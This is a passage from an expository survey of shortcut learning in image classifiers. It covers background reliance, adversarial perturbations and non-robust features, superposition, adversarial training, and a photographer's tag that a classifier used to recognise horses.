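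The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds minus its accuracy on objects pasted onto random ones. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy by themselves. Both sets of images contain these flaws, so their effect should largely cancel out.

The table compares two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only to tell the nine classes apart.

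| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background alone (tiled) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet network did only slightly better on backgrounds alone than the 11 per cent expected from guessing, so it was not a pure background detector. Across the architectures tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes.

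The nine-class ResNet-50 had a larger gap than the ImageNet one because matching backgrounds helped it more, not because wrong backgrounds harmed it more. The two networks were almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. The ImageNet network could also choose from 630 classes outside the nine groups, which may have lowered its score on backgrounds alone. For example, it could label an empty beach "seashore", which is a better answer than any fish.

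Xiao and colleagues tested whether narrower classes make a network rely less on backgrounds. They trained networks on the same pictures divided into between nine and 144 classes, and the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Using more training pictures made no noticeable difference. They left the question open.

This result limits the earlier argument about goldfish and tench. Competition among fish classes can keep the network from labelling empty water "goldfish", but the network may still label it as another kind of fish.

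### How much the background carries

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures without objects, and these networks classified about 40 to 50 per cent of the original photographs correctly. The one trained on tiled backgrounds scored 50 per cent on new tiled backgrounds and 49 per cent on photographs that included the object. Some of this accuracy comes from the size of the area covered where the object was, rather than from the scenery. A network trained only on objects against black classified about 23 per cent of background-only pictures correctly, apparently by using that size.

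Such networks trained only on backgrounds, so their scores measure how much information backgrounds contain. The 43.6 per cent in the table is better evidence of what an ordinary classifier uses, because that network had trained on whole photographs. Using the background isn't necessarily a fault, since the network had to pick one of nine classes and "fish" is a sensible guess for a coral reef.

A background can make a network misclassify an object in plain view. Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5 per cent of the cut-out objects had at least one background that made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects.

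The 87.5 per cent figure is a worst case. If someone tried each object on 3,600 backgrounds, 450 from each of the other eight classes, and each background had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading the network, at least one would mislead it for 97 per cent of objects. Accuracy on random backgrounds is more representative, and the nine-class ResNet-50 was still right about three times in four on those.

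Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35 per cent of test pictures required their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but got the same object wrong on a random background. This network, trained on a smaller set of pictures, was 86 per cent accurate on original photographs, 74 per cent on same-class backgrounds and 54 per cent on random ones. More than a third of the fall from 86 to 54 per cent therefore occurred even with a suitable background, and probably came mostly from cutting and pasting the objects.

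More accurate ImageNet networks also did better on backgrounds alone. But their accuracy rose faster on objects with mismatched backgrounds, and the gap tended to shrink.

### Fish, water and a shrunken goldfish

These accuracies are averages over nine classes, so the effect for fish could be larger or smaller. For the fish class, Xiao and colleagues' appendices show one fish in every version and the five backgrounds that most often led the network to predict "fish".

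In *TExplain*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to convert a vision transformer's final features into input for a language model, which then wrote 1,000 sentences for each picture. For the fish class, "water" stood out more among the frequent words than the fish did. "Man" was also common, presumably because of anglers holding up their catch. Taghanaki and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the classifier relies on shortcuts. But they had trained the converter on captioned photographs, and captions of fish pictures often mention water. The word counts indicate that the features contain information about water, but not whether the classifier uses it to choose the label.

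The crowd workers' judgements from Singla and Feizi's search are more closely tied to the label, because the search kept only features that add a lot to a class's logit. In Salient ImageNet, all five workers chose "background" for *feature 1365* of the class "coho salmon", and four of them mentioned the water. Three of the five chose "background" for a feature of the stingray class.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, removed the objects from ImageNet's validation photographs, filled the holes with generated scenery, and ran ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on the empty scenes. They name eleven classes that the network still recognised especially often, including snorkel, gondola, canoe and geyser. These four all involve water, but each usually has its own kind of scene, such as a Venetian canal for gondolas. None of the eleven is a fish. This fits the idea that water in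 the background favours a particular class only when few other classes share the same setting, although eleven classes are weak evidence.

Fatima and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds at several sizes. In one of their illustrations, ConvNeXt labelled a real goldfish correctly when it was 112 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. At 84 pixels, the label changed to "sea lion", which they attribute to the background. This is the reverse of the imagined detector's error, because the classifier misses a goldfish that is present.

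The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes with the object in the centre.

| Share of the picture covered by the object | Its own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |

The differences of 19 to 30 points are much larger than the 6 points on ImageNet-9. ResNet-50 had to name the exact class here, and the objects were much smaller than the average ImageNet object, which fills about half the picture. Fatima and colleagues also pasted whole rectangles, which had hard edges and included some of the old background. The background gap therefore depends on the test as well as the network, and a figure for "reliance on backgrounds" means little without the size of the objects and the list of possible answers.

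### Cows on beaches and wolves in snow

The cow on the beach is an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a study of camera traps. These cameras stay in one place and photograph whatever animal sets them off, so many pictures share almost the same background. If most of the bobcats in the training set walked past one camera, the rocks and bushes in front of it would predict the label "bobcat".

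Beery and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from some cameras and tested them on pictures from others. The classifiers did well at familiar locations and much worse at new ones. The photographs are unedited, unlike those in ImageNet-9, so pasted edges can't explain the fall in accuracy. But a new location also changes the light, the camera angle and the distance to the animal, so the background may not be the only cause.

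The often-cited classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow was bad by design. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. To find out whether people would notice the problem, they showed 27 students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after the group saw which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions. The experiment is good evidence that such explanations can expose a shortcut, but it doesn't show how often classifiers learn to rely on snow by accident.

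### Training on swapped backgrounds

If a background predicts the label only because of how people collected the photographs, developers can remove that correlation by changing the backgrounds during training. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. It correctly classified 71.5 per cent of new pictures made the same way, compared with 53.6 per cent for a network trained on the original photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on random backgrounds scored only about 15 per cent when shown backgrounds alone. But it was also less accurate on original photographs, scoring 73.2 per cent compared with 86.0 per cent for the other network.

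Most of that loss of almost 13 points seems to come from training on pasted pictures rather than from ignoring the background. In the same experiment, a network trained on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds could still use the background, yet it reached only 75.0 per cent on original photographs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) also reports that retraining only a network's last layer reduced its reliance on backgrounds in ImageNet-9, with very little loss of accuracy on the originals.

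Swapping backgrounds requires knowing where the object is in each training picture. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate this step by training a second network to mark the patches that contain the object. A few hundred hand-labelled pictures were enough to train it (287 for one dataset). Another network fills the hole that removing the object leaves in each background. The program then resizes, shifts and rotates each object at random and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

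They tested the method on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto scenes of water or land. In the harder version, every training picture shows a water bird on water or a land bird on land. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified only 33.4 per cent of pictures correctly for the worst combination of bird and background. With swapped backgrounds, that figure rose to about 92 per cent, and overall accuracy from 68.4 to 95.1 per cent. The quality of the filled-in scenery mattered little, and even leaving the hole unfilled could give strong results.

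Waterbirds suits the method unusually well because its images were also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The training pictures with swapped backgrounds therefore resemble the test pictures, and the drop in accuracy that Xiao and colleagues found on ordinary photographs is unlikely to appear. Swapping backgrounds also makes no sense for a class such as "seashore", whose label names the background.

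### CLIP and the polar bear on grass

CLIP networks learn from captioned pictures on the web, so the associations they learn may differ from those in ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test for these networks, called CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected animal photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP network on them. For each of 45 classes, they put the photographs with the background on which the network was most accurate in an "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in a "hard" group. This gave 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The network recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent of those on grass.

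Overall, its accuracy fell from 67.1 per cent on the easy photographs to 37.0 per cent on the hard ones. Twenty other CLIP networks also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. The fall was smaller for larger networks and for those trained on carefully filtered data, but more training pictures alone did not reliably reduce it. Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP networks, although earlier tests had found CLIP more robust.

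Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which a CLIP network did badly, which makes their test harder for CLIP than for networks trained on ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers, but its test included companions from Neuhaus and colleagues' collection, which came from the errors of ImageNet classifiers. Each type of network did worse on the test built from its own type's mistakes, so neither result shows which type relies less on shortcuts in general.

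The groups can also differ in more than background. The easy flamingos are in water, while the hard ones are against the sky and so are likely to be flying. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined this problem by grouping similar patches of a picture and blocking one group at a time inside a CLIP network. They measured how far the picture's match with the predicted label fell each time, and checked whether the patches that lowered it most belonged to the animal or the background.

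The network misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.2 and 7.3 per cent of these errors to the background, or about 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of all photographs. Background errors would therefore explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

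This method probably misses some effects of the background. Blocking patches shows which parts of the image support the predicted label, but an error depends on the difference between that label's score and the right label's score. Suppose a jaguar's spots add 10 to the score for "cheetah" and 11 to the score for "jaguar", and dry grass adds 2 to "cheetah" alone. Most of the support for "cheetah" comes from the spots, so someone using this method would attribute the error to the animal, even though the classifier would have answered "jaguar" without the grass.

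Removing the background avoids this difficulty. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP networks on CounterAnimal with a method that isolates the object before classification. For two of the stronger networks, the differences between easy and hard photographs stayed at about 10 and 6 points. Something other than the background, perhaps the animals' poses, must account for much of the difference in those networks.

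Agarwal and colleagues also changed the background while trying to keep the object the same. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average on the 33,000 edited images than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others.

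This is strong evidence that unusual settings can cause CLIP to fail on some classes, but it probably overstates the effect of the background. The comparison lacks edited pictures with a suitable background, like those in Xiao and colleagues' same-class version, so it counts any damage from the editing as an effect of the background. That damage may be small, since Agarwal and colleagues report in their supplement that people who compared the pictures rated how well the object was preserved at 4.86 out of 5 on average.

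### Asking a language model whether the object is there

Researchers can ask a multimodal language model directly whether an object is in a picture. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) did this with five models in *SpurLens*. For each object, GPT-4 suggested cues that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. The researchers then asked the models about the photographs at both ends of the ranking. They did this separately for photographs with and without the object, and kept the cue that made the largest difference.

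The table gives the share of "yes" answers, averaged over 100 ImageNet classes. The cues include companion objects as well as backgrounds.

| Model | Object with cue | Object without cue | Cue without object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
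| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

A yes-or-no question is the closest real parallel to the imagined goldfish detector because it has no rival classes. These models wrongly answered "yes" for at most about one in five pictures that contained only the cue, but that was still many times more often than for pictures without the cue.

Keeping only the strongest of many cues produces larger differences than a typical cue would. Photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as a hydrant in a warehouse being partly hidden. All five models, the newest from February 2026, are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

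Warning the models about misleading cues helped little. When Hosseini and colleagues told Qwen2-VL which cue misled it most, its false "yes" answers to pictures with the cue but not the object fell from 9.5 to 4.8 per cent in a related test. But it also recognised fewer objects shown without the cue, 88.9 per cent instead of 91.9, so part of the change came from a greater tendency to answer "no". When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, it classified 86.5 per cent of Waterbirds pictures correctly, but only 70.6 per cent for the worst combination of bird and background.

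Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the patches that contained the object before the models processed the picture. Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" for 50 per cent of pictures with strong cues and 37 per cent of those with weak ones. These rates are hard to interpret because a picture with missing patches is unlike anything the model normally receives. The model also answered "yes" for 6.6 per cent of completely black pictures, which have no object or background to prompt that answer.

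### When the background is good evidence

People use backgrounds too. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background* describes an experiment that showed participants the same objects in different scenes. In the first tenth of a second, their brain activity reflected the background rather than the type of object. This is only an early stage of recognition, but it suggests that a classifier that responds to the background hasn't necessarily learned the wrong thing.

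Using the background makes more sense when the object is hard to see. Suppose water appears in 90 per cent of fish pictures and 10 per cent of bird pictures. If a blurred shape is equally likely to be a fish or a bird, water around it raises the probability of a fish to 90 per cent. If the picture clearly shows feathers and a beak, and the probability of a fish from the object alone is one in 1,000, the water raises it to only 0.9 per cent. A classifier that combined the evidence correctly would therefore have a small background gap for clear objects and a larger one for blurred or tiny objects. Some of the increase that Fatima and colleagues found as objects shrank could be good use of context.

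The calculation is only as accurate as its figures for water. At a duck pond, water is no longer nine times as common around fish as around birds, and a classifier that still used the old ratio would label too many ducks as fish. If the pond has no animal in it, "fish" is wrong whatever the ratio. A classifier limited to nine classes has no better answer, but the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested could have answered "no".

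## Small perturbations that carry predictive features

A classifier can depend on patterns too faint for people to notice, as well as on visible cues such as water and anglers' hands. Researchers have found these faint patterns by searching for tiny changes to an image that change the predicted label.

### How tiny changes add up

Let L(x, y) be the loss, the number that training lowers. For an image classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label y, so it rises as that confidence falls. To find an adversarial perturbation δ of a picture x, a program looks for the change that will

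maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bound ε keeps the change small. Some researchers apply it to the largest change in any single number in the picture, and others apply it to the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. To produce a particular wrong label t, the program lowers L(x + δ, t) instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an approximate solution that takes a single step:

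δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, this changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph. Most later work uses projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and moves the picture back within the bound whenever the total change exceeds it.

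Goodfellow and colleagues explained why this works using a linear score, w·x. A perturbation δ adds w·δ to the score, and this is largest when every change has the same sign as its weight. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs (about as many as VGG has), changes of 0.01 and an average weight of 0.01, the rise is 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 15. Suppose the score is the goldfish logit minus the tench logit. An image classified as a tench with a lead of 7, or 99.9 per cent confidence, is then classified as a goldfish with a lead of 8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.04.

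Real networks are nonlinear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more bends in a network's output along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions, and concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. The bends rule out an exact formula like ε·m·n, but small changes can still add up despite them. More importantly, the linear explanation doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns.

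### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*: the faint patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

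average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ.

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed perturbation of every picture, so that for some γ above zero,

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but small perturbations can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose two patterns in the linear score each cover all 150,000 inputs with weights of size 0.01. In goldfish photographs, one has a strength of 0.1 at every input and the other has a strength of 0.005, little more than one brightness step. The table treats each pattern separately.

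| Strength of the pattern | Contribution to the goldfish score | After the worst perturbation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 135 |
| 0.005 | 7.5 | −7.5 |

On ordinary photographs, both patterns favour the right answer, and standard training makes use of anything that does.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing but the perturbations predicted the label. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50. Then they chose a target class for each training picture, perturbed the picture towards that class in 100 steps, and labelled it as that class. A picture that still plainly showed a cat might now be labelled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

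The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. The perturbations changed each color value in an image by about two brightness steps on average. In one version, each image's target class was random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was relabeled "deer" and every deer "dog".

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
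|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to judge, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dog breeds. If its test set keeps ImageNet's proportions, a network that always output "dog" would score 58 per cent. Training with fixed targets wouldn't encourage that output, since the dogs were labelled "cat", but the CIFAR-10 results are still clearer evidence.

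The result with random targets has another possible explanation. A perturbation towards "deer" might make a cat's colours and outline very slightly more like a deer's. Because the cat's own visible features don't predict a randomly chosen label, a new network could learn from this faint trace of a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten features that he could prove were robust. A linear classifier restricted to those features and trained on the random-target pictures classified 23.5 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. He calls this a weak lower bound, so leakage may account for a good part of the 63.3 per cent.

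With fixed targets, robust features point to the wrong label. Every deer in the training set is labelled "dog", so a network that relies on visible features will call a real deer a dog. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81 per cent on this version, below chance. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained gave the correct label to 43.7 per cent of test photographs and the next label in the list to 16.2 per cent, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. When they made the perturbations with a network trained to resist such changes, a new network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label to 5.8 per cent and the next label to 65.5 per cent.

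Some perturbations therefore contain real regularities of the data and are not just random errors of one network. The patterns that changed the ResNet-50's answer also occur in photographs that neither network had trained on, where they tend to accompany the right class. This would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures and found that the ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled pictures.

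A non-robust feature can be a shortcut, like water in goldfish photographs, but the experiment doesn't show where the patterns come from. They could come from an animal's fur, the background, or traces left by the camera or the image file.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations contain no such regularities. He searched for changes that would fool one network, f, but not ten others trained for the same task. His program lowered

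L_f(x + δ, t) + average of L_i(x + δ, y),

where L_f is the loss of the network under attack and L_i the loss of each of the others. The second term steers the search away from patterns that the other networks also treat as evidence for the wrong class.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10. The table gives his results for a Euclidean bound of 2.5, five times the bound Ilyas and colleagues used.

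| | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the network under attack | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Produce the same wrong label in a new network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Retrained network gives the correct label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Retrained network gives the next label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on his perturbations learned almost nothing from them and relied on the visible object. When he instead limited the largest single change to 8/255, even with standard perturbations the retrained network relied more on the visible object, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. How much a network relies on faint patterns rather than visible ones therefore depends on the perturbations used.

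Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data. With further training it fit the wrong labels, which made it so sensitive that a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture.

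Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all perturbations come from useful features. Eliminating the errors that Nakkiran exploited would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They added that his perturbations did not fool new networks, which also learned nothing from them, and that this fits their explanation of transfer. Both results can be right. A perturbation that fools one classifier is weak evidence of a pattern in the data unless it also fools separately trained classifiers.

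### Useful for labels, but for little else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the faint patterns are outside classification. They made pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them without labels. The tasks were matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures.

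On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the normal accuracy in all three tasks and in ordinary training with labels, while non-robust features kept as little as 31 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features kept 65 per cent in training with labels but 14 per cent in the noise-removal task.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their conclusion is a good reason not to treat these features as general visual knowledge, but it doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, because a pattern can predict the labels of new photographs without helping to fill in a missing patch. A feature can also be useful for many tasks without being a core feature. For example, features of the water would help a network fill in the hidden parts of a goldfish photograph, even though the water isn't part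 of the fish.

### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers, so the directions for the classes can't all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly raises or lowers the readings of others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ (with length 1), the reading for feature j is

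aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

An ordinary photograph activates few features at once, so unrelated features add little to the "goldfish" reading, but a perturbation can slightly activate many. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with "goldfish" by 0.1, activating each by 0.2 adds 2 to the reading.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks for which they could calculate the best perturbation. Gradient search found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). The share of perturbations that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks arranged their features more similarly. The researchers also found the predicted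 structure in vision transformers with an artificially narrow layer before the logits. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and that training the networks to resist perturbations reduced superposition. For ResNet-18 they had only indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into simpler features, worked better on the more robust versions. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not show that superposition causes the network's errors.

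Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A perturbation towards "deer" might consist of traces of unrelated things rather than faint patterns found in real deer photographs. A new network trained on these traces would recognise real deer only if it packed its features together in much the same way as the first network. The transfer results of Stevinson and colleagues suggest this is possible, but Gorton and Lewis didn't test it by repeating the relabelling in their main experiments.

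### Training against perturbations

In adversarial training, the program perturbs each batch of pictures to raise the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)].

In the linear example, the worst perturbation subtracts 15 from each pattern's contribution. The strong pattern still contributes 135, but the faint one now contributes −7.5, so training on such perturbations reduces the faint pattern's weights. Random noise is a poor substitute because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random changes, and the networks still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of digits altered by one-step perturbations. Training on one-step perturbations cut the error rate on such digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

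Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to filter non-robust features out of CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they altered another, randomly chosen picture until the network's last-layer features for the two matched. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures without adversarial training. It correctly classified 85.4 per cent of unperturbed test pictures, and 21.9 per cent after perturbations of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. On the perturbed pictures, a network trained the same way on the original pictures scored 0 per cent, and the adversarially trained network scored 70.9 per cent.

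So changing only the data had made the new network more robust. But Li and colleagues found that networks trained on such filtered pictures had only limited robustness against stronger attacks, and hardly any when they learned from the pictures in other ways. The filtering experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the relabelling one.

### Why robust networks produce recognisable images

Gradient ascent makes the changes to an image that raise a logit most for their size. In an ordinary network, these include adding faint, fine-grained patterns, so the generated image fills with noise. After adversarial training, such patterns have little effect on the logit, and raising it much requires larger changes to features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues proved a limited version of this for a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of data points. In the worst case, the robust classifier's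 gradient points more directly from the centre of one class to the centre of the other than an ordinary classifier's does.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes two demonstrations that start from existing pictures. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a robust network on handwritten digits. The perturbations that fooled it were visible edits, such as erasing some of a 9's loop so that it looks like a 4 or a 7. Guy Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs by up to 30 in Euclidean distance, whereas two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. Changes chosen to alter a robust network's answers also altered people's answers, but random changes of the same size did not.

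Neuhaus and colleagues found that a perturbation-resistant network had learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds, so adversarial training doesn't remove such associations. A feeder is a robust feature because it is large and easy to see. A goldfish detector that relied on water would probably still do so after adversarial training, and would produce a clearer picture of the water.

An image generated from a robust network doesn't show what an ordinary network has learned, even if both trained on the same photographs, because the ordinary network may rely on patterns that the robust one ignores. Ilyas and colleagues warn that making explanations look more natural can hide such patterns. Some of the noise that regularisers remove from a generated goldfish may therefore be part of what the classifier uses to recognise goldfish.

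### What robustness costs

If non-robust features help to predict labels, a network that does not use them should be less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to perturbations. RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives averages for the tests that limit how much any one pixel value can change.

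| Test | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each network with an ordinary one. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published results instead of training them under matching conditions, so differences in training may account for some of the lost accuracy. For many of the CIFAR networks he also had to use an ordinary network with a related architecture, but the ImageNet comparisons all use the same architecture.

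The most robust CIFAR-10 network in his July 2026 comparison correctly classified 93.6 per cent of ordinary pictures and 75.3 per cent of attacked ones. The best ordinary network reached 99.5 per cent on ordinary pictures. The newest robust networks in the comparison date from 2024.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 per cent accuracy under attack by training on 300 million generated pictures. From smaller training runs, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ calculations. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so the forecast assumes about a billion times more computation than they tested.

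In a small study, the researchers estimated that people would also score only about 90 per cent on the attacked pictures, because roughly one in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. A classifier with a perfect score would therefore be agreeing with some labels that people would reject.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared the range of pictures that networks and people assign to a class. Starting from noise, they generated pictures that a network assigned to one class with more than 90 per cent confidence, then estimated how many independent directions these pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A class region that extends in nearly every direction is close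 to almost any picture, which would explain why small perturbations can reach it and why fooling images are so easy to find.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust. But even in the most robust networks, the regions had far higher dimensions than the set of photographs, and the pictures generated from them looked like the class to people only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people also recognise cats in drawings and under visible noise, which a set of photographs leaves out. The correlation also doesn't establish that either lower dimension or robustness causes the other, since adversarial training could produce both separately.

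## Text tags, image borders and hospital markers as predictors of the label

A picture also contains traces of how it was made, such as a photographer's tag in the corner, the padding that makes it square or the faint blocks left by compression. These traces are not part of the scene, but a classifier can use them as shortcut features, just as it can use the water behind a fish.

### The tag on the horse pictures

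*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that measures the edges in small patches across the picture, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and adds up the results with learned weights. Both classifiers give a separate yes or no for each class, as the imagined goldfish detector would.

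The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks pictures of its class above all others, was 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

To see what the answers depended on, Lapuschkin and colleagues made relevance maps. Their method starts with the classifier's score and passes it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share that depends on how much it contributed. At the end, each pixel p has a relevance R_p, and the relevances add up to the score:

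R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

The generated image for the two-input goldfish detector showed mostly fish, but the relevance map of a pond photograph would give more relevance to the water than to the fish. A relevance map can therefore show that the detector relies on water when the generated image does not, but only for one photograph at a time.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector maps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. Similar tags turned out to be on about a fifth of the horse pictures, in a collection that researchers had used for almost a decade. (The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, so it comes close to being a real version of the goldfish detector.)

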